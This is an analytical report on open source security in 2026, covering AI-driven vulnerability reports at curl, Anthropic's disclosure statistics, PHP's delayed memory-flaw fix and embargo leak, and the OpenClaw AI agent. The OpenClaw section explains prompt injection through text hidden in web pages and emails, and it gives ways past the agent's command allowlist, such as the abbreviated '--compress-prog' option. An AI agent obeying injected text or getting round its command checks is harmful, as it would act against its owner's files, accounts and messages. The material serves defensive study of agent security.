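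In the talk, Stenberg estimated that one in six reports used to identify a real vulnerability and that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. In his slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), he put AI-generated junk at 30 to 70% of submissions but said the exact rate was hard to assess.

Stenberg suspected that people were sending these reports for the money. curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for a confirmed vulnerability, depending on its severity. According to AISLE, the programme paid out over $90,000 for 81 discoveries in seven years. The project first tried other remedies. It made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

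At the end of January 2026 the project closed the bounty and moved its reports from HackerOne, a commercial platform for handling them, to GitHub. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

Stenberg says the false reports had almost disappeared by the spring, but closing the bounty may have had little to do with it. On 4 February he wrote that early figures showed hardly any difference. An audience member at his talk said that reports to their project had risen by 600%, although it had never offered a bounty. The models were also improving quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

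### From false reports to true ones

Stenberg dates the change to March 2026 and calls the new period "high-quality chaos" in the title of a blog post (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the number of reports had doubled again and the confirmed share had returned to about 15 or 16%, roughly the earlier rate of one in six. In his weekly email of 11 April, Stenberg counted seven new reports, one of which the team had confirmed.

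In the first half of 2025, curl received two security reports a week and 5% were genuine, which came to about one real vulnerability every ten weeks. In May 2026, it received more than seven a week and 15% were genuine, which came to at least one real vulnerability every week. Genuine reports also take longer to handle than false ones, so the maintainers' work grew faster than the number of reports.

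By late May, with half the release cycle left, the team had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. When Stenberg emailed on 12 June, it had 18. The 14 October release fixed 22. By November, the total for 2026 had reached 81, about as many vulnerabilities as the bounty had paid for in seven years.

Most of these flaws were minor, which for a while made the excitement about AI look overdone. In May somebody with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, used it to scan curl. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours' work the security team accepted only one, of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was mainly marketing, though he thought that modern AI tools in general were far better than older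 code analysers.

In September Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner, a tool for finding flaws in open source code, to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. A malicious server receiving an upload from curl could make curl use memory it had already released and, in rare conditions, could run code on the user's machine. A crash was far more likely (Stenberg, *A UAF turned RCE*, 2026). The curl team rated the flaw HIGH, only the third such rating since 2021. It confirmed the report within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on 14 October, 29 days after receiving the report. The team had to find this report among many trivial ones, so it could not safely have ignored them all.

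### A month off, then public reports

The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. They had warned reporters in advance, and only one person seems to have sent a report anyway, to Stenberg's private address. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg writes that the team felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing feature proposals that had been waiting. No company bought a support contract to keep its access, and he concluded from this that commercial users were not worried. He did not know whether attackers had gained anything from the break, but thought it unlikely.

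The pause gave the team a rest without reducing the flow of reports, and in October Stenberg described all the key maintainers as overloaded. From 26 October the project asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and kept only reports at the two highest levels private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below those levels. libxml2, by contrast, had stopped keeping any flaws private.

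Stenberg doesn't expect public reports to take less work, but he hopes more people will help judge severity, propose fixes and look for related mistakes. Researchers were already using AI to search for gaps in the fix whenever curl announced a flaw, and they can now do this before the release. Attackers also have more time, often several weeks, to study flaws before users can patch them. This matters most if a reporter has rated the severity too low, but Stenberg isn't very worried because reporters almost never understate a problem.

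The team would have liked to ignore the least serious reports, but rejecting them takes time too. Reporters who disagree with a project can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue. In February 2026 one reporter appealed over a bug that occurs only when a user types a web address that the internet's naming system does not allow. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June before agreeing with curl on 24 June.

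### The Linux kernel and other projects

The Linux kernel's security team saw a steeper rise, according to estimates that one member, Willy Tarreau, gave in an LWN comment at the end of March 2026. The team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week in 2025, with false AI reports accounting for the increase. Since the start of 2026 it had been receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct, and had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them. Even five a day is more than ten times the rate of two years earlier.

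The kernel could find more people because many companies employ kernel developers. Smaller projects faced the same trend without that reserve of developers. Maintainers of dozens of projects, including Firefox, git and Django, also described the trend in response to a poll Stenberg ran on the social network Mastodon, according to daily.dev. PHP also had a queue of reports by the autumn. After a surge at Drupal, a system for building websites, funders began to pay engineers to handle such loads.

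### Found against fixed

The largest public record of flaws found by AI comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos to secure their software. Anthropic also searches open source code itself and publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which the table shows as of 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
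| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers after the report | 629 |

The stages do not form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. Delays still occurred both before and after reports reached maintainers. Nearly 33,000 candidates had not reached any maintainer, which Anthropic attributes to its own shortage of people to check them. About 12% of the flaws that had reached maintainers had a fix, which is within the 5 to 26% range that Lbath and colleagues found for reports sent in bulk.

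A lower count of fixes, from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), received more attention. VulnCheck used Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, it counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

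KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two counts. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 includes only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger count is probably more accurate. VulnCheck itself found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number of fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so each had a reason to prefer its own figure.

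Even by the larger count, the queue is long. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the totals in May as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed. Even if all 629 fixes by November were for flaws reported by May, 967 of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later, well past the usual embargo. Some may have been duplicates that Anthropic later removed, or bugs that maintainers chose not to fix. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Maintainers who already miss a 90-day deadline will find the shorter one harder to meet.

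In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of unverified findings from AI tools. After checking them, the two companies privately sent six projects a total of 99 reports, or about 16 each. This spared maintainers much of the sorting, but the 99 are reports rather than fixes, so the figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 629.

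### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Anthropic says that the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed. curl's experience explains why this figure is compatible with maintainers' complaints. In October the project joined the OSS Scanner programme, which now scans any accepted project for free, and on 5 November it received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

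| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

The team found a real problem in 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, but a vulnerability in only 11%. The firms that check Anthropic's findings decide whether a bug is real, and Anthropic's rate includes bugs that maintainers decline to fix. Maintainers must also decide whether an attacker could use the bug, which often takes longer. The share of vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what it counted as one. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with an average of about 43% earlier in 2026.

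Overstated severity adds to maintainers' work by making urgent reports harder to pick out. KIberblick, citing VulnCheck's article, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The curl batch had 44 low ratings and one medium, and the maintainers still lowered the medium one.

### What makes a report quicker to handle

curl can reject some reports by pointing to a document, as Log4j does with its threat model. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists problems the project does not consider vulnerabilities. Three of the five flaws listed in the Mythos report of May were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The security team still needed hours to assess all five, so the documentation reduced the time spent arguing over them more than the time spent reading them.

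Maintainers also ask for a reproducer, a small program or script that triggers the flaw. This request exposes invented reports such as the HTTP/3 one, and developers can turn the reproducer into a test for the fix. Stenberg says that AI has made reproducers easy to create, so a project can now demand them without excluding beginners. A reproducer shows that a bug exists, but not that it is a vulnerability. Many of the 45 reports in the November batch included one, but most were still ordinary bugs.

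Stenberg's guide for reporters, *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, adds that a human should write the first paragraph and explain the flaw and its harm in a few sentences. AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive. He argues that someone who cannot write that paragraph doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also asks people with several findings to check how the project wants to receive them, perhaps as one list or at a slow pace. When the 45 reports arrived, he posted them on GitHub over several days to spare the rest of the team.

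Grouping duplicates saves maintainers from judging the same flaw twice. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these entries as repeats of the company's own findings, though VulnCheck took the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The company found that it had already reported many of the duplicates to maintainers, so some maintainers had received reports of the same flaw more than once.

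Proposed patches help, but they are rarely ready to use as written. In his February talk, Stenberg said that AI-written patches were never good. By November, a few patches in the OSS Scanner batch were almost exactly right, but most needed human work, and eleven of the 41 problems were still open when he wrote. His guide asks for a patch anyway, because one that is 80% right saves time.

Hardly anyone has measured how much time these practices save. One of the few results comes from KIberblick, which runs its own AI search for flaws, checks each one and sends it with a proof that maintainers can follow. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. The 80% figure comes from the company itself, which chose a small set of projects, but it is consistent with the higher fix rates that Lbath and colleagues found for curated reports.

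### A backlog or a lasting load?

Tarreau suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, so the kernel team might be clearing a long backlog. OpenSSL's history supports this, since its surge of reports after Heartbleed mostly concerned old code and ended after three years. At curl, earlier AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. The Mythos scan then found about twenty ordinary bugs and one vulnerability. Stenberg thought that flaws were slowly becoming harder to find. Maintainers can also check changes with the same tools before merging them, as curl does, which should reduce the number of new flaws.

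The overlap between independent searches would be a better guide to how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in the same program. If 50 are the same, a standard estimate puts the total at 100 × 100 / 50, or 200, so most have already been found. If only five are the same, the estimate is 2,000. Both estimates are probably too low, because easy flaws turn up in every search. Repeats within Anthropic's own findings are weak evidence that few flaws remain, since similar models searching in similar ways tend to find the same flaws.

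The curl figures up to November do not yet show a decline. The October release had 22 vulnerabilities, the most of any release mentioned here, after eight months of heavy reporting. New models keep finding flaws that older ones missed, such as the OpenSSL bugs from 1998. New code also brings new flaws, and curl merges about 11 changes a day. Rewriting curl in a memory-safe language would not end the problem, since by Stenberg's count memory errors caused only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities.

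The number of reports could also stay high after the serious flaws run out. curl's options can be combined in an almost unlimited number of ways, and Stenberg says that people now use AI to try strange combinations and report every oddity as a vulnerability. This could continue indefinitely, since each report takes the sender almost no effort. In a well-tested project like curl, dangerous flaws will probably become rarer, but triage will probably still take much more work than it did in 2024. The amount of work will depend partly on how firmly the project refuses trivial reports. Projects that have never scanned their code with AI still have most of their backlog to work through.

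Even a temporary surge in reports can last too long for a small team. OpenSSL at least had several full-time developers to work through its surge. In October 2026, about seven months into curl's surge, Stenberg expected no decrease for several more months and said that few projects could handle such a volume for long.

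## PHP and the flaws patched in October 2026

PHP is a programming language for building web pages, and about 70% of websites use it. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, which researchers called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. A PHP developer had found the first signs of one of them in 2024. Unlike Log4j, xz and libxml2, which depended on volunteers when their troubles began, PHP already had a foundation that paid developers, but fixing that flaw still took about two years.

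### Who looks after PHP

Most site owners get PHP with their publishing system. WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and Magento all run on PHP (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). The core of PHP, called the engine, reads a site's code, runs it and manages the memory that each visitor's request uses. Outside developers write extensions that plug into the engine, for example to connect to a particular database.

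The PHP Foundation, a non-profit, pays contractors to work on the language. It received $730,534 in contributions in 2025, enough to pay about seven developers $100,000 each for a year. The OpenSSL Corporation, which looks after a single library, had 21 staff that year.

A separate security team handles reports of flaws in PHP itself. Alexandre Daubois, one of its members, describes it as a small group of volunteers and developers funded by the Foundation. Daubois (2026) reports in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and 14 October and closed 106 other reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. That is about one confirmed vulnerability and seven closed reports a week, much like the load at curl. The team still had a backlog. Daubois writes that a crash that can't be reproduced takes as long to rule out as a real bug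 does to confirm.

The team has advantages that smaller projects lack. It assigns its own CVE identifiers, so it doesn't have to wait for GitHub, where some reviews were taking weeks. It uses an OpenAI model, available only to approved defenders, to test claimed attacks and group reports that share a cause. A person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. Daubois's post came out one week before the emergency release, so the team was working through this queue while it secretly prepared the most important fix in PHP's recent history.

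### What the 2024 audit led to

In 2024 the security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external security audit in years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which also funded work on Log4j, paid for it. Quarkslab reported 17 security issues, two of them of high severity, and 10 informational remarks, according to a message on the mailing list of the security project Openwall (2025). The PHP Foundation counted three issues as high severity.

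The memory flaw was not on Quarkslab's list. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of it while repairing an issue that was on the list. The audit therefore helped only indirectly, by sending a paid developer into the right part of the engine. CIRCL's *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, a copy of the published results, states that the PHP team had addressed all identified issues. That could be accurate for Quarkslab's findings while the developer's discovery remained open, but a reader would have had no reason to suspect an open problem.

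The first flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while preparing some of its internal data. PHP could leave the data half finished and later treat it as complete, which corrupts memory. The second flaw patched in October was related. After a serious error, PHP could keep referring to memory that had belonged to an earlier request, and a later request could then use it. The Foundation's account traces only the first flaw back to 2024.

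In 2024 the developers could imagine an attack that used the memory flaw, but they had no working exploit, so they gave priority to other problems from the audit that had obvious consequences. Most security teams would have done the same, because treating every theoretical attack as urgent would delay work on real ones.

### Why every fix had a cost

The security team developed several competing fixes. According to the Foundation, some would break existing sites, some would give attackers a new way to take sites down, and some would require changes to many extensions.

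Three hypothetical fixes could each cause problems. If PHP stopped all work on a page the moment memory ran out, the half-finished data could do no harm, but a site that runs its own code after such an error would behave differently. If PHP shut down the whole process that served the page, it would also discard the damaged data, but an attacker could keep causing the error until nobody could load the site. If all code in the engine were changed to prepare its data in a safer order, extensions would need the same change because they prepare data too, and some of their developers may have stopped maintaining them years ago.

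Each approach shifts the burden to different people, who have no say in the decision. The team also had to consider speed, because nearly every request passes through this part of the engine and even a small delay would affect a large share of the web. Log4j's maintainers had faced a milder version of this problem when they kept a feature they disliked to avoid breaking their users' programs.

### Consensus and too few experts

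The security team decided by consensus. The Foundation writes that the team struggled to choose between the fixes and feared shipping the wrong one. Work stalled and restarted repeatedly over months. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, gives a harsher account, reporting that officials took no action in 2024. Both report that no fix reached users.

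Requiring consensus makes it easier to leave things as they are than to change them. Suppose a team of six has three possible fixes for a flaw, and two members prefer each. If everyone has to agree, no fix ships until four people give up their preference, while the flaw stays in place without anyone having to approve it. A majority vote would not settle this immediately either, because no fix has four votes. The team would have to compromise or hold a second vote between two of the fixes. The Foundation says PHP's team has begun moving to majority decisions and encouraging compromises.

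The Foundation also blames a lack of resources. Few people know the engine well enough to judge such a fix, and those who do had many other duties. The two causes probably made each other worse. An expert who raises an objection but has no time to work on an alternative can unintentionally delay a consensus decision for weeks. With more experts, somebody could have finished one of the designs and tested it against popular extensions, which would have shown whether some of the fears were justified.

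The Foundation was unusually frank in calling the delay "a structural failure", but it had less to lose from this diagnosis than the word "failure" suggests. One cause was the consensus rule, which belonged to the security team, and that team runs separately from the Foundation. The other was a lack of resources, which donations would help to fix. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the Foundation now wants companies that run on PHP to pay for its security. None of this makes the diagnosis wrong.

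### Working attacks in August 2026

The Foundation began strengthening its security work a few months before anyone had a working attack. In May it created an Ecosystem Security Team to help with triage and coordination. Volker Dusch became its AI security engineer in residence, a paid engineer who works within the community to help maintainers with security. Daubois joined in July to handle reports, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to make PHP more resistant to attack.

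The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open source projects. Calif's researcher had found a serious OpenSSL flaw earlier in the year. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack based on the 2024 memory problem. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and Wiz reported it on 24 August. On 18 September OpenAI sent further ways to attack it.

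Krebs quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that the attack required a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that AI models had made such attacks easier to develop. Wiz sells security products and OpenAI sells the models, so both gain from this explanation, but the dates support it. PHP's developers had known about the problem since 2024 without finding an attack, and Calif found one within 12 days of starting.

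AI was not the only difference. Calif's researchers specialise in building attacks and were working on PHP as a project, while PHP's developers had the rest of the language to look after. Earlier in the year, the Foundation had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Mythos, with help from the funding programme Alpha-Omega, but it does not credit that scan with finding the attack. A strong model was probably not enough without people who knew how to direct it.

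From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. It reached users 71 days later, within the usual 90-day limit.

### The embargo and the leak

The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published on 19 August, advises other PHP projects on how to keep a flaw secret and calls coordinated disclosure the most important principle. Many organisations had to keep PHP's own flaws secret. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz already knew about them. Linux distributions and companies that support old PHP versions received the patches in advance so that they could prepare their own packages. The plan was to publish everything on Thursday 22 October.

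| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin circulating online |
| 20 October, later | The security company watchTowr confirms that the flaws are real; Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare turns on rules to block attacks on the sites it protects |
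| 21 October, early | Chainguard publishes software images that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of PHP's emergency release |

The leak began when a user of the forum Hacker News cited a "reliable source" for an announcement on 22 October of two flaws that could give attackers control of PHP servers, according to Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026). The post was later removed, but copies had already spread on social media. It wrongly gave the severity score as 10.0, while PHP gave 9.2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user had not known that the information was under embargo, so someone had passed it on without mentioning this.

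Attackers could learn from the rumour where to look and how little time they had, though not how to exploit the flaws, and watchTowr's confirmation gave them reason to look. Calif's video revealed more. The company deleted it, but copies circulated, and Greig reports that the Foundation believes they sped up other people's attempts to build an attack. The Foundation watched several of these attempts on Tuesday evening and found none that worked.

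PHP's developers could not release the fix at once because they were still packaging it, but they brought the release date forward by a day. They had announced the release time and the severity of the flaws, without details, in *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026), from the project's news archive. They had also reserved the right to publish earlier if the flaws became public or attacks began.

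Then Chainguard, which also offers patched copies of Ingress NGINX, published its patched PHP images before everyone else. Attackers could now compare the old and new versions of PHP to see what had changed, while most users still had nothing to install. The Foundation said this disregarded weeks of work by many parties. Chainguard did not answer The Record's questions about it. The early release protected Chainguard's own customers, but any distributor could use that argument to ship first, and an embargo works only if none of them does.

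### Sites offline and patches that came late

Hundreds of sites went offline on 21 October, including government sites in Europe and elsewhere. Many owners had shut theirs down before the patches came out, according to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. This was a sensible precaution because, on one common type of server, an attack could work before any of the site's own code had run, so careful owners were just as exposed. Cloudflare reported attempts to exploit the flaws that day.

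Ubuntu released its updated packages on the same day, which suggests that giving distributors the patches early had helped. With Heartbleed, Ubuntu had learned of the flaw at the same time as attackers. Even so, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it had installed. Log4j's users had similar trouble, though PHP is easier to find than a library five levels deep in a program's dependencies.

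Many servers had no official update to install. PHP supports only versions 8.2 and later, and the flaws affect every version since 5.4. Although its rules did not require it, the security team wrote minimal fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 for people able to build PHP from source. Greig cites a VirusTotal count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000, or 15%, used versions that PHP no longer supported, and only 85,000 used the latest releases available before the emergency. These numbers do not measure how many servers were vulnerable, because Linux distributions often fix an old version without changing its main version number. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

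Two days after the release, another way to run code on PHP servers became public, through a feature that tracks file uploads. It needed an unusual combination of settings and code, so the team advised users to turn the feature off and left the fix for its next regular release, 27 days later, on 19 November. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *PHP schließt sieben kritische Sicherheitslücken* that this release fixed 17 flaws, seven of them critical. One of the seven was in an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Log4j's maintainers had also needed a second attempt, but they had written their first fix in days, while PHP's developers had spent ten weeks on theirs, with several people working full time.

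The November flaws put fewer sites in danger. In *PHP 19 November 2026 Security Releases*, a post for people who manage many websites, Taylor (2026) found that WordPress and Joomla sites with default settings were not exposed to the critical flaws, but recommended updating anyway. But administrators who had rushed to update in October had to do so again four weeks later. The PHP team had planned to publish version 8.6.0, a major release, on the same day.

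### How long an embargo can hold now

An embargo can fail in two ways: someone who knows the secret can let it out, or someone else can find the flaw independently.

The first risk grows with both the number of people who know and the number of days they must keep quiet. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance per day of leaking the secret, the chance that 20 people keep it for ten days is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. With 100 people, it falls to 37%. If the 20 people have to wait 71 days, as PHP's did between the report and the release, it falls to 24%. Real people are not equally careless and leaks are not independent, but the example shows why a project should tell distributors as late as it can. Telling them too late can also do harm, as Heartbleed showed.

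The risk of independent discovery is harder to estimate, and AI has probably raised it. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz reported the same underlying problem within two weeks of each other. Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme, so their two reports may not have been fully independent, and all three groups had better access to models and to PHP's developers than most attackers do. Still, if three groups of defenders can find a flaw within two weeks, it is not safe to assume that attackers will miss it for ten weeks. Amazon's record from 17 October was a sign of trouble three days before the public leak. An attacker may have found the flaw independently, or somebody inside the embargo may have been testing an attack, as may have happened with Log4j.

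Small clues led to attacks quickly even before these models existed. In 2021, the first known Log4Shell attack came within about two days of parts of the fix becoming public, and the attack was simple enough to type into a chat window. Complicated flaws used to give defenders more time, because few people could build the attack even when they knew where the flaw was. Krazit attributes the secrecy around PHP to how quickly current models can produce attacks for newly discovered flaws. If that is right, defenders are losing the extra time they had for complicated flaws, which take the longest to fix.

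At PHP, 23 hours passed between the first public rumour and the scheduled release. None of the attack code that the Foundation examined on the first evening worked, and Cloudflare was blocking attacks by the next day. One case cannot give a reliable limit, but a project should probably assume that it has less than a day after the first clue. To be able to release at an hour's notice, it would have to finish packaging the fix before telling anyone outside the small group that wrote it. PHP had not done this, and the remaining work took most of a day.

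### What the money did

The Foundation argues that its funding made the response possible by letting several people work on the fix full time, including nights and weekends, while others coordinated with distributors and companies. This is hard to dispute, because most of the people who strengthened PHP's security work had arrived in the previous few months, and a volunteer team with the same ten-week deadline would have had to fit the work around other jobs, as Log4j's did. PHP also got the audit, the AI models and a place in OpenAI's programme because it had the Foundation.

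Money was also available in 2024, when it paid for the audit and for the developer who found the memory problem, but the problem then stayed open for about two years. Paying people to find flaws made more work for the few who could fix them, as bulk reports from AI companies did for other projects in 2026. The funders had paid for an audit of limited duration, but the fix needed someone to take responsibility for it until it was finished.

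More money in 2024 might have helped, but less than the sum suggests, because few people knew the engine and training more takes years. A specialist hired to build an attack could have shown how serious the problem was, though if Wiz is right about how hard that was, probably few people could have done it then. Changing the decision rule would have cost almost nothing. Greig reports the Foundation's claim that its leadership would now hear much sooner about a flaw whose fix is held up by hard trade-offs, which is also mainly a change in procedure.

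Proof that the attack worked ended the stalemate in August. The candidate fixes had the same drawbacks as before, but leaving the flaw alone had become the worst option, and the team shipped a fix within ten weeks. Funding explains why this took ten weeks instead of many months, but not why the team needed a working attack before it could choose a fix. A fix released in 2025 would have quietly removed the more dangerous of the two October flaws and left time to repair any mistakes before attackers were looking for them.

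## OpenClaw: an AI agent that became popular within weeks

OpenClaw is an open source AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its owner's computer. Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna, started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by mid-February 2026 it had 200,000 stars on GitHub. The project had no established way to handle vulnerabilities when people began sending it about a dozen reports a day, whereas PHP already had a security team, a foundation and paid specialists when outsiders built working attacks on it.

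### What OpenClaw can reach

The owner installs OpenClaw on a laptop or server, connects it to a language model and links it to messaging accounts such as Telegram or Slack, then writes to it as they would to a colleague. According to the United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, it runs constantly in the background, reads files, browses the web, sends email and executes commands.

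*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces how a request travels through the program. If the owner asks on Telegram for a list of large files, the Telegram adapter checks that the sender is on a list of approved people. The gateway, which connects the other parts, queues the message. The agent runtime adds the earlier conversation, stored notes and installed add-ons, and sends everything to the model. If the model replies with a command, a process on the owner's machine checks it against a list of allowed commands and runs it.

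All of these parts have the same rights on the machine, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that no internal barrier keeps a fault in one part from spreading to the others. A developer who builds on a library decides what the finished program may do, but OpenClaw is already a finished program and has all the rights of the person who starts it. Heartbleed let strangers read fragments of a server's memory, but someone who takes over OpenClaw can read the owner's files, send messages in their name, use stored passwords and run programs.

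An attacker may not need a flaw in the code, because the model also reads web pages and emails and can mistake text hidden in them for the owner's instructions. This is known as prompt injection. In *State of the Claw*, a talk from spring 2026, Steinberger accepted that any agent with private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send messages carries this risk.

### Growth and maintainers

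Steinberger first called the project Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot in January after a trademark dispute, and settled on OpenClaw on the 29th. Around then it gained 60,000 GitHub stars in 72 hours, according to UNU. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use.

The star counts in the table come from UNU, Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) and GitHub. The monthly commit counts come from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of the project's public history.

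| Date | Stars | Activity | Who looked after the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | 2,151 commits in the month | Steinberger, who made every release |
| Late January 2026 | 60,000 gained in 72 hours | | Steinberger, who still made every release |
| Mid-February | 200,000 | 3,400 open pull requests | Steinberger, who was joining OpenAI, and volunteers |
| April | | About 30,000 commits so far, from nearly 2,000 people | Volunteers, with help from company engineers |
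| May | 370,000 | 16,832 commits in the month | Steinberger and a larger group, most with other jobs |
| Late August | 388,000 | Over 80,000 commits so far | A foundation with full-time staff, and volunteers |

The number of people with merge rights does not seem to be public. GitHub's article from August introduces Steinberger and six other maintainers, two of them employed by the foundation, but there may be more.

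OpenClaw had many volunteers but far too few people who could judge their work. In March alone, people opened 16,859 pull requests and 11,211 issues. Twenty maintainers working every day would each have had to judge about 27 pull requests a day, not counting security reports. Some contributors had hundreds of pull requests at once, using automated tools that searched the project for things to change. Steinberger, quoted by The AI Corner, said that more than 18,000 people opened an issue or pull request in the first eight months, and that almost 3,000 had commits in the project.

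The maintainers also created much of their own workload. In May the project recorded nearly four times as many commits as OpenSSL did in all of 2025. Steinberger said he had run up to about ten coding agents at once. Many commits are small, but there were so many that no one had much time to read them closely.

### One click to take over an installation

The best-known early flaw is CVE-2026-25253. OpenClaw's control page took a gateway address from the link used to open the page, connected to that address without asking the owner, and sent it the owner's token for controlling the agent.

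An attacker could put their own server's address into such a link and get the owner to open it. The owner's browser would then send the token to the attacker. With the token, the attacker could control the installation and run code on the owner's machine, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026).

Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw, and the CVE record followed on 1 February, giving the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The attack worked against someone using OpenClaw alone on their own computer, which is the use its maintainers say they designed it for.

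### Where the other flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories, published between 31 January and 15 April, by the part of the program they affected. The gateway had the most, with 121, of which 54 were critical or high in severity. The messaging adapters had 119. Another 77 concerned the check on which commands the agent may run.

OpenClaw supported 15 messaging platforms, and many flaws in the adapters arose because each one checked the sender in its own way. Several identified senders by a name that users can change. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, an attacker could take the display name of an approved person and then give the agent orders.

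The command check also failed repeatedly because it tried to judge from a command's text whether the command was safe. For example, `sort` is normally harmless, but its option `--compress-program` makes it start another program, so OpenClaw blocked that option. `sort` also accepts shortened option names, so an attacker could get past the block by writing `--compress-prog`. This flaw had a severity score of 9.9. The maintainers could block each new spelling, but researchers could then find another.

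Because of these patterns, the number of advisories is a poor count of separate mistakes, and fixing flaws one at a time took a lot of work. Suwansathit and colleagues blame a design in which each part decides for itself whom to trust. They found that an attacker could combine the flaws in three advisories, none of them critical, to run code on the owner's machine without logging in.

Standard code scanners would have missed most of these flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested two scanners on 217 OpenClaw advisories, and Semgrep detected 21.7% and CodeQL 13.8%. With rules written for agents, Semgrep detected 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%. But on current code, the new rules produced many false alarms that a person had to sort out.

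### Installations open to the internet

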